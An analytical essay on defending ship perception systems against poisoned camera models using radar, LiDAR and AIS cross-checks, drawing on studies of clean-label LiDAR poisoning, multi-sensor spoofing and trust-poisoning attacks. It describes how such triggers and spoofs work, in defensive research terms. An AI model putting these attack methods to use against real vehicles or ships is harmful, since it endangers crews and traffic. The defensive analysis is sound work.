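An attacker who can't find one way to poison both channels may be able to poison the second separately. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) reports that LiDAR data are harder to attack than images, but that attacks on LiDAR are becoming more common and more sophisticated.

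The Mirage attack, which makes a LiDAR detector report pedestrians and cyclists as cars, requires very little access. Parsons and Li imagine an attacker who attaches an object to a few parked cars and waits for a data-collection vehicle to drive past. The attacker never opens a training file. Annotators correctly label the cars as cars, and the detector learns to associate the object's cluster of points with that class. Later, the detector may classify a pedestrian carrying the same object in a backpack as a car.

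The attacker doesn't need the victim's model either. Parsons and Li designed the cluster with a different LiDAR network. When they poisoned 0.5% of the training scenes, the main victim, PointPillars, detected an average of 73% of pedestrians and cyclists as cars and missed another 26% without reporting a car in their place. Poisoning between 5% and 12% of the scenes raised the share detected as cars to at most 83%.

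These numbers overstate the strength of the evidence. The researchers counted any car prediction within 3 metres of the cluster with a confidence score of at least 0.1, a threshold low enough to include detections that many systems would discard. A ball of random points disrupted detection of every pedestrian and cyclist, so adding a dense cluster to a person may be enough to confuse the detector. The main comparison also doesn't include an unpoisoned detector tested with the same cluster, which would show how much of the effect depended on poisoning.

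The attack also worked less well on another detector, SECOND, even though the researchers poisoned 10% of the scenes, enlarged the cluster and accepted cars up to 5 metres away. The designed cluster made SECOND label 47.5% of people as cars, while the random ball did better, at 56.5%. When the researchers counted only predictions with a score of at least 0.5, the cluster did better, at 25.5% compared with 8% for the ball.

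Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of the poisoned model's loss of accuracy on ordinary scenes to the extra round of training, because a model poisoned with the random ball lost slightly more. But both models were trained on poisoned data, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of the poison. A third model, given the same extra training on clean scenes, would separate the two.

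A cross-check with a clean camera model should expose Mirage, because the camera would still show a pedestrian. Parsons and Li did not test this. They do show that an attacker can reach the LiDAR channel the same way as the camera channel, by placing an object where the developer collects data. The same object could carry a coloured patch for the camera and reflectors for the LiDAR. As with other clean-label poisoning, checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

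The attack would be harder at sea. To make a model mistake a buoy for a tanker, the attacker would have to attach the object to tankers while the developer was recording them, and tankers are much harder to get access to than parked cars. Marine radar also offers fewer features in which to hide a trigger, because an echo is a blob with a strength and a rough size, whereas LiDAR records shapes in fine detail. Mirage is therefore only weak evidence that an attacker could poison a marine radar model in the same way.

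### The cost of attacking several sensors

The usual reply is that attacking several sensors at once is much harder than attacking one. Walter and colleagues rely on this argument, and it has some merit. In their tests, the three checks removed the false contacts completely when the attack affected only the camera, but reduced the loss by only 35% when it affected radar and AIS together. Attackers therefore have a reason to attack the second channel too, and the defence depends on how much harder that is.

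Poisoning both channels can be hard when they are built separately. The attacker needs to get into two supply chains or two sets of recordings, and either attempt may fail or attract attention. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, both succeed 9% of the time. The attacker also has to prepare two triggers that work in the same light and weather and at the same range, and each channel tends to need its own specialist knowledge.

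When both channels' files are kept in the same store, an attacker who can poison one channel can poison the other with little extra work. If radar recordings had been in a folder next to the camera pictures, the malicious software in the Plymouth group's earlier attack could have changed both. The attacker would have had to design a radar trigger but would not have needed a second break-in.

Timing is also often manageable, because an attacker who owns the object can mount everything on it. This is easier than making false signals from several transmitters line up on a moving ship, which is difficult. Parsons and Li point out that a trigger fixed to a bicycle moves and turns with the bicycle, so the attacker doesn't need tracking equipment. The same applies to a patch, a reflector and an AIS transmitter on one buoy.

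An attacker doesn't always have to corrupt the second channel's model, because defeating whatever the check compares is enough. For example, a large reflector could defeat a check on radar echo strength. If the system treats a missing comparison as a pass, an attacker might also jam the radar so that there is nothing to compare. Whether a second sensor makes an attack harder therefore depends on the particular check and how the channels are built, not on the number of sensors.

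### A radar check with fixed rules

One way to keep poison out of the radar channel is to avoid using a trained model there. Walter and colleagues say the parts of their defence could range from simple hard-coded rules to deep neural networks. But their size check learns from labelled examples, so an attacker could poison it too, by labelling some examples as plausible when they pair a small radar echo with an AIS message reporting a tanker's length.

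A fixed rule needs no examples. For contacts within 400 metres, it might be:

flag "tanker" if the echo extends less than 60 metres both in range and in bearing

With a 5-degree beam and a 0.05-microsecond pulse, a 3-metre buoy at that distance has an echo about 11 metres long and 38 metres wide, so the rule flags it. A 200-metre tanker's echo exceeds 60 metres in at least one direction from any angle. These are geometric estimates that a crew would have to check against their own radar. If a tanker's bow hides part of its deck, the tanker might appear as two short echoes and raise a false alarm.

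AIS needs no trained model either. Its messages are digital data with fixed fields, so a program can read the type code and length directly instead of using a detector to find symbols in a picture of the screen. That removes one model that an attacker could poison, but it doesn't prevent false messages.

The rule on echo size would also work if a backdoor changed the camera model's box, because the echo's extent comes from the radar alone. Changing the box would make any width calculated from it unreliable. For a buoy 300 metres away to look as wide as a tanker seen end-on, the box would have to be about ten times too wide. A crew member looking at the screen would probably notice, but software might not.

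Attackers can still change the rule, its 60-metre limit or the software that pairs the contacts. But a reviewer can read a rule of a few lines and understand it completely, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers in a neural network. Attackers can also manipulate the signal. A single strong reflector doesn't lengthen an echo much, but a line of floats with reflectors or a device that transmits false echoes might. Both require equipment at sea near the victim, where somebody may see it.

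A fixed rule will usually be less accurate than a good trained model and can make only coarse distinctions, but it may still be the better check against poisoning. Suppose the rule wrongly accepts 10% of buoys as large ships, while a trained radar model does so only 1% of the time but has a backdoor that works in 80% of attempts. When the camera model misclassifies a buoy carrying the trigger as a tanker, the rule catches the error 90% of the time, while the trained radar model catches it 20% of the time.

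## What an alarm proves and what it costs

When a rule that checks radar echo size flags a buoy that the camera model labelled "tanker", the crew learns that the label and the echo don't match, but not why. The camera model may contain a backdoor, but it may also have made an ordinary mistake, or the radar may be at fault. Most alarms will have nothing to do with an attack, but the crew usually has to act before anyone can find the cause.

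### Possible causes of a disagreement

*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) lists small changes to the input, physical patches, sensor faults, tampered communications and unfamiliar conditions among the causes of wrong outputs. A cross-check adds another cause, wrong association. The table shows what each cause would probably look like and what further evidence would help confirm it.

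| Cause | Likely appearance | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the camera model | The same confident wrong label whenever a certain pattern is in view | The label changes when someone covers the pattern, and a similar model trained on trusted data gives the right label |
| Run-time patch | The same as a backdoor | The patch also fools a similar model trained on trusted data |
| Ordinary model error | Mistakes on distant, hazy or unusual objects, without a common pattern | Errors become more frequent as conditions worsen |
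| Sensor fault | Many contacts wrong at once, often in the same way | Fixed objects on the chart, such as a lighthouse, also appear in the wrong place |
| False radar or AIS signal | An echo or message that fits nothing else | A second radar band, or the transmitter's radio characteristics |
| Wrong association | The label fits a neighbouring echo | The conflict disappears once the two objects move apart |

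Even a very small sensor fault can cause a mismatch. *Cross Modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring* (2021) shows that poor synchronisation between a camera and a LiDAR unit can separate their boxes for the same object. On a boat turning at 2 degrees per second, a camera clock that runs half a second late shifts every bearing by 1 degree, which is enough to pair a picture with the wrong echo in a crowded channel.

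Nothing authenticates the identity number in an AIS message, so *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) proposes identifying each transmitter by its small imperfections, which are harder for an attacker to control than the contents of a message. A shore station that has recorded a ship's earlier transmissions can test whether a new message comes from the same equipment. This would expose someone else using a known ship's identity, but not a ship that had entered its own length or type incorrectly.

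A ship can also unknowingly send false positions if someone feeds its GPS receiver counterfeit signals. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026) measured this worldwide with AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels. One way to distinguish such an attack from a single faulty receiver is to check whether other ships have the same problem. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) searches AIS data for impossible jumps in position, then keeps only those in which several vessels jump together from one area to another. In dense traffic, some innocent errors still pass both steps, including data gaps and sudden jumps back to port, and the researchers conclude that AIS data alone can't establish the cause.

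### Which sensor is wrong?

When two sensors disagree, comparing them often doesn't show which one is at fault, as Zhou and colleagues also point out. A "tanker" with a small echo produces the same conflict whether it is a mislabelled buoy or a real tanker whose echo the radar has mostly lost.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, worked out how many sensors it takes to name the faulty one. Their method compares distances instead of objects. LiDAR measures distance directly, and two cameras side by side can estimate it because a near object shifts more between the two pictures than a far one. The system compares two such sets of distances and calculates

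error = number of pixels where the distances clearly disagree ÷ number of pixels compared

The detector raises an alarm if the error exceeds a threshold. Each comparison involves three sensors, so any of the three could be responsible for a single alarm. The researchers therefore used one LiDAR unit and three cameras, and made three comparisons, all of which included camera 3.

| Attacked sensor | LiDAR, cameras 1 and 3 | LiDAR, cameras 2 and 3 | Cameras 1, 2 and 3 |
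|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | Conflict | Conflict | Agreement |
| Camera 1 | Conflict | Agreement | Conflict |
| Camera 2 | Agreement | Conflict | Conflict |
| Camera 3 | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |

Every row has a different combination of conflicts, so the combination identifies the attacked sensor. When one sensor was under attack, the method identified it correctly in 98% of cases. The method always needs at least three uncompromised sensors.

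Comparing distances from three cameras wouldn't catch the mislabelled buoy, because a backdoor can change the label without changing any distances. One poisoned model could mislabel the images from all three cameras while their distances still agreed. To resolve a disagreement about a label, a third sensor has to provide evidence about the object's class without relying on the suspect model. A thermal camera with a separately trained model might do this. If it identified a buoy and the radar detected a small object, the ordinary camera's "tanker" label would probably be wrong, as long as the other two sensors didn't share a fault.

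The object's track over time can also help. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, which tests whether an object's class fits the way it has moved. Reifschneider notes that PercepGuard takes the movement from the camera's boxes, so an attack on the camera can affect both the label and the track. Taking the track from radar avoids this problem.

Zhou and colleagues suggest another way to use time, which they haven't tested. A model would predict the current scene from the last few moments, and the system would flag whichever sensor differed more from the prediction. Suppose the camera model labels an object "buoy" for several minutes, then switches to "tanker" when the ship is close enough for the trigger to work. If the echo hasn't changed, the camera model is more likely to be at fault. But if the label was wrong from the first sighting, the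 prediction would probably contain the same error, and the camera model's label would match it.

### Measured detection and false alarm rates

Most tests of cross-sensor checks come from road vehicles, and none of the tests below involved a poisoned model.

An early example is LIFE, a check on cameras and LiDAR that Liu and Park (2021) presented in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, LIFE matches the objects that the two sensors detect in front of the car and compares distinctive points in the camera image with the LiDAR distances. It also predicts each sensor's data and compares the prediction with the data that arrive. Liu and Park tested LIFE against simple spoofing, and the survey notes that it lacks a fuller evaluation.

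*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* compares the relationships between objects in the camera image with those in the LiDAR data. A general-purpose AI model lists relationships from the image, such as "van in front of truck", and fixed rules produce a similar list from the LiDAR boxes. In the study's attack, an object's false LiDAR position still lines up with the camera image, even when the attack shifts it by more than 40 metres. But the shift can change the relationship between a van and a truck, and then the two lists conflict.

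The study demonstrates this on three scenes, two with a moved van and one with a moved pedestrian, and gives no detection or false alarm rates. According to the study, noisy data can also produce incomplete lists and wrong conclusions. The relationships it uses concern position, so the check would miss a wrong label in the right place.

The next table gives the measured rates. Zhang and colleagues ran the first two checks, and Reifschneider ran the third.

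| Check | Attack | Detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances from one LiDAR unit and two cameras | False obstacle in the LiDAR data, glare in the cameras, or both | 99.9% | Set at 1% |
| Objects that separate camera and LiDAR models found | The same | 60–65% | Not stated |
| Camera label against closing rate | Simulated direct runs at 15–20 knots by boats labelled recreational | 94–95% | 4.3% of ordinary encounters |

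The 99.9% detection rate applies to very conspicuous attacks, in which the spot of glare was at least as tall as the picture. When Zhang and colleagues made the glare smaller, the check missed most attacks that covered 5% to 15% of the picture, and its detection rate passed 90% only when the glare covered about 24%. A trigger patch on a buoy would cover far less. They also set the 1% false-alarm rate themselves, by choosing a threshold that 1% of their unattacked samples exceeded.

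Comparing objects, which is closer to what a ship would do with a buoy, did much worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that the false data often covered no important object, or only part of one, so the two lists of objects still matched.

A low number of alarms can also be misleading, because two sensors that both miss an object don't disagree about it. Cao and colleagues found that their camera and LiDAR detectors disagreed on 34–35% of objects between 10 and 50 metres away, but on only 23% of those beyond 50 metres. The rate fell because both detectors missed the same 58% of objects at that distance, not because they had become more reliable.

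An attacker can also produce false agreement. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) simulates an infrared projection that makes a camera detect a false object and a LiDAR signal that adds matching points in the same place. In 400 street scenes, the attack succeeded against a fusion model 85.5% of the time. A cross-check would have had little to flag, because the data from both sensors showed the same object.

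### How many alarms would be real

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 contact in 100,000 carries a trigger, the check catches 95% of these, and 2% of all other contacts also cause a disagreement. These numbers are invented, but 2% is modest compared with the rates that Cao and colleagues measured. The share of alarms that come from a trigger is

share of real alarms = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

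where p is the share of contacts with a trigger, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. In 10 million contacts, there would be 100 triggers and the check would catch 95. It would also flag about 200,000 ordinary contacts, so only about 1 alarm in 2,100 would be real.

A ship that meets 500 contacts a day would therefore get about 10 false alarms a day and one real alarm every seven months. A crew that had investigated 2,000 alarms without finding an attack would have good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

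Catching more triggers hardly helps, because even if the check caught all of them, only about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be real. The false alarm rate matters far more, and it would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000 before half of the alarms were real. Researchers usually test at much higher rates. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), a paper on cars that share sensor data, sets its defences' thresholds to flag 5% of normal traffic. At that rate, only about 1 alarm in 5,300 would be real in this example.

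*Safe Perception* (2022) observes that a monitor has to keep false alarms very rare and still catch the objects that the main system missed, but that improving one usually makes the other worse.

The result also depends heavily on p, the share of contacts that carry a trigger. Most ships may never meet a trigger, and every poisoning alarm on those ships is false. If a navy had reason to think that 1 contact in 100 carried a trigger, it could expect about a third of the alarms to be real with the same equipment. A warning from another ship, or from the supplier of the camera model, can therefore change the estimated chance that an alarm is real more than a better sensor can.

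An alarm that wasn't caused by poisoning may still reveal a real error. If haze makes the camera model mistake a buoy for a tanker, the crew needs to know. *VaLID* (2024) uses camera detections to verify LiDAR detections and removed 63.9% of the false ones on average, with no attacker involved. A shipowner could reasonably install a cross-check to catch ordinary errors and treat any protection against poisoning as a bonus.

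### Why repeated scans help less than they seem to

The system could wait for several disagreements in a row before raising the alarm. If scans were independent, 2% of ordinary contacts would produce a disagreement on a single scan, but only 8 in a million (0.02³) would produce three in a row. A triggered contact would produce three in a row 86% of the time (0.95³). About half of the alarms would then be real, compared with 1 in 2,100 when a single disagreement raises the alarm.

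But the scans aren't independent. Spray on the lens may be gone by the next scan, while an oddly shaped barge looks odd every time. The table divides the 2% of ordinary disagreements into those with a lasting cause, which appear on every scan, and those that appear at random.

| Ordinary contacts with a lasting cause of disagreement | Real alarms after one scan | Real alarms after three scans |
|---|---|---|
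| None | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 120 |
| 1.5% | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,750 |

If most disagreements have lasting causes, waiting for more scans adds almost no evidence. A radar that turns 24 times a minute completes three scans within about 5 seconds, and a ship at 12 knots moves only some 30 metres in that time. The light, the viewing angle and the faults in both sensors will be nearly the same for each scan. Three disagreements over ten minutes, from different sides of the object, would be much better evidence than a hundred consecutive ones.

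Many of Reifschneider's attack simulations reuse the same recorded approach, so the study calculates uncertainty from the number of separate trips, not the number of simulations. Ship operators should likewise count all alarms from one encounter with one buoy as one case.

Waiting for more observations also leaves less time to respond. In Reifschneider's simulations of boats attacking at speeds typical of the fastest vessels in their class, the closing-rate check left a median of 2.3 minutes before the boat arrived, and the speed check left 1.1 minutes. Another ten minutes of observation would have taken too long. A ship approaching a moored buoy in open water can wait much longer.

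### From an alarm to a finding of poisoning

An alarm about one output does not prove that the model is poisoned. Investigators also have to show that a pattern causes the wrong label and that the model learned this association from corrupted data.

They first need the evidence, so for every alarm the ship should save the camera image, the radar data, any AIS messages and the version of the camera model. It should also save some ordinary contacts, because a pattern in most of the alarms means little if it is just as common elsewhere.

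Investigators can next look for what the flagged cases have in common. One ship would rarely have enough cases, since with the numbers above it would catch fewer than two triggers a year among 3,650 false alarms. A fleet of 100 ships with the same model would catch about 170 a year among 365,000 false alarms. Investigators could keep only the confident "tanker" labels on small, nearby echoes, then group them by weather, place and appearance. A cluster in fog suggests ordinary error, while a cluster around a coloured patch in all weathers is more suspicious. Grouping would not reveal an attacker who used the trigger only once.

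Investigators then retest the model on each saved image with the suspected patch covered. As a control, they cover an equal area elsewhere on the object, since hiding any part of a buoy might change its label. If the label changes from "tanker" to "buoy" in 45 of 50 images when they cover the patch, but in only 3 of 50 when they cover another area, the patch is very probably the cause. They can also paste the patch onto pictures of other buoys and see whether the model labels those as tankers.

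This still doesn't separate a backdoor from a run-time patch, which could pass the same tests. To tell them apart, investigators need a comparison model trained on trusted data, preferably with the same design as the suspect model. Reifschneider's run-time patches hid 18–29% of the boats from the detector when the attacker prepared them on a differently sized model of the same family. On a detector with another design, they hid only 5–8%. So if a patch fails on a comparison model with a different design, it might just be a run-time patch tuned to the suspect model. Even with the same design, the test is imperfect, because run-time patches often fail on closely related models too.

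The strongest evidence is in the training data. If investigators find 100 pictures of buoys with the patch, all labelled "tanker", they have the likely source of the behaviour. They can retrain the model without those pictures and check that the patch no longer works. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) shows that an attack on one class can lower overall accuracy by no more than that class's share of the data, so investigators should again score buoys separately in this test.

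The training data may also point to an innocent explanation. Suppose an oil company paints the same logo on its tankers and its mooring buoys, and the training set contains only the tankers. The model could learn that the logo means "tanker" even if nobody had changed a file. False labels don't prove intent either, because a careless annotator could have made them. Investigators would have to find out who added the pictures and when, which is possible only if the developer kept records. A shipowner without access to the training data may be able to show only that a certain patch reliably fools the model, which is enough reason to replace the model but not to accuse anyone.

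### What to do in the meantime

The crew can't wait for an investigation, so the system needs a response that is acceptable even when the alarm is false, and safe even when an attacker triggers the alarm on purpose.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the contact's confidence score | A real ship may disappear from the screen | Send a false AIS length for a real tanker so that it fails the size check |
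| Alert the operator | The operator has less attention for other things | Cause so many alarms that the crew stops checking them |
| Slow down | Lost time, and a risk from traffic behind | Delay a ship where it is easy to attack |
| Ignore the camera | The crew loses the best evidence of what objects are | Discredit the camera, then send false radar signals |

Alerting the operator relies on people who may be tired or busy, though it seems the most harmless of these options. Reifschneider cites an experiment with simulated security cameras in which two-thirds of the operators missed an important event in the area they were watching. Experienced staff did no better than beginners. Slowing down is more reliable but delays the ship. If each of ten daily false alarms slowed the ship for 5 minutes, it would spend 50 minutes a day at reduced speed.

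Researchers have already built attacks designed to set off the defence. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes one against software that detects manipulated text, and suggests dismissing the alarm whenever the text classifier is very confident. On a ship, this would help the poisoner, because backdoored object detectors tend to give their wrong labels high confidence, as they did in the BadDet tests.

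The best evidence on discrediting a sensor comes from cars that share what they detect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, propose using LiDAR scans from neighbouring cars to detect spoofing. Some systems go further and reduce their trust in any car that disagrees with the others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, turned this rule against an honest car. (Their "trust poisoning" doesn't involve corrupted training data.)

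The TrustFlip attack uses a physical object that looks different to LiDAR from different directions. One version is two parallel boards with a gap between them. From directly behind, the laser light passes through the gap and the car's detector finds nothing, while cars to the side detect a vehicle. The car behind sends its data unaltered, but the defence treats it as malicious. In simulated traffic and recorded street scenes, the defences flagged or suppressed the targeted car in up to 88% of cases. The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the detector and the defence to design the object, but doesn't have to break into any car.

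Requiring repeated disagreement would not stop this attack, because the object stays in place and keeps causing the same conflict. Making the defence more sensitive doesn't help either. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that the sensitivity that lets a defence catch subtle false data also makes it easier to use against an honest car. As a partial remedy, each car marks the areas where its own data look doubtful, and the others ignore those areas when judging its honesty. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%, depending on the test.

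An attacker might do something similar at sea with a few small buoys and large sheet-metal radar reflectors. The camera would correctly detect the buoys, and the radar would pick up strong echoes. If the system responded by giving the camera less weight everywhere, the attacker would have effectively disabled a working sensor. Nobody seems to have tested this on a ship.

Rules that automatically discard a report can be dangerous even without an attacker. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a study of mirror attacks on LiDAR, gives the example of a real obstacle in low light that the camera misses and the LiDAR detects. A simple consistency rule would discard the LiDAR's correct report.

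Limiting the response to the disputed contact is safer. Zhou and colleagues suggest lowering a sensor's weight only in the part of the view where it conflicts with the other, which would also limit what an attacker gains from a false alarm. The crew could keep both reports on the screen and choose a course that is safe under either. If the object could be a tanker or a buoy marking shallow water, the ship would leave enough room for a tanker and pass on the correct side for the buoy. This requires a short detour if the channel is wide enough. Otherwise, the ship may have to slow down until someone can identify the object through binoculars.
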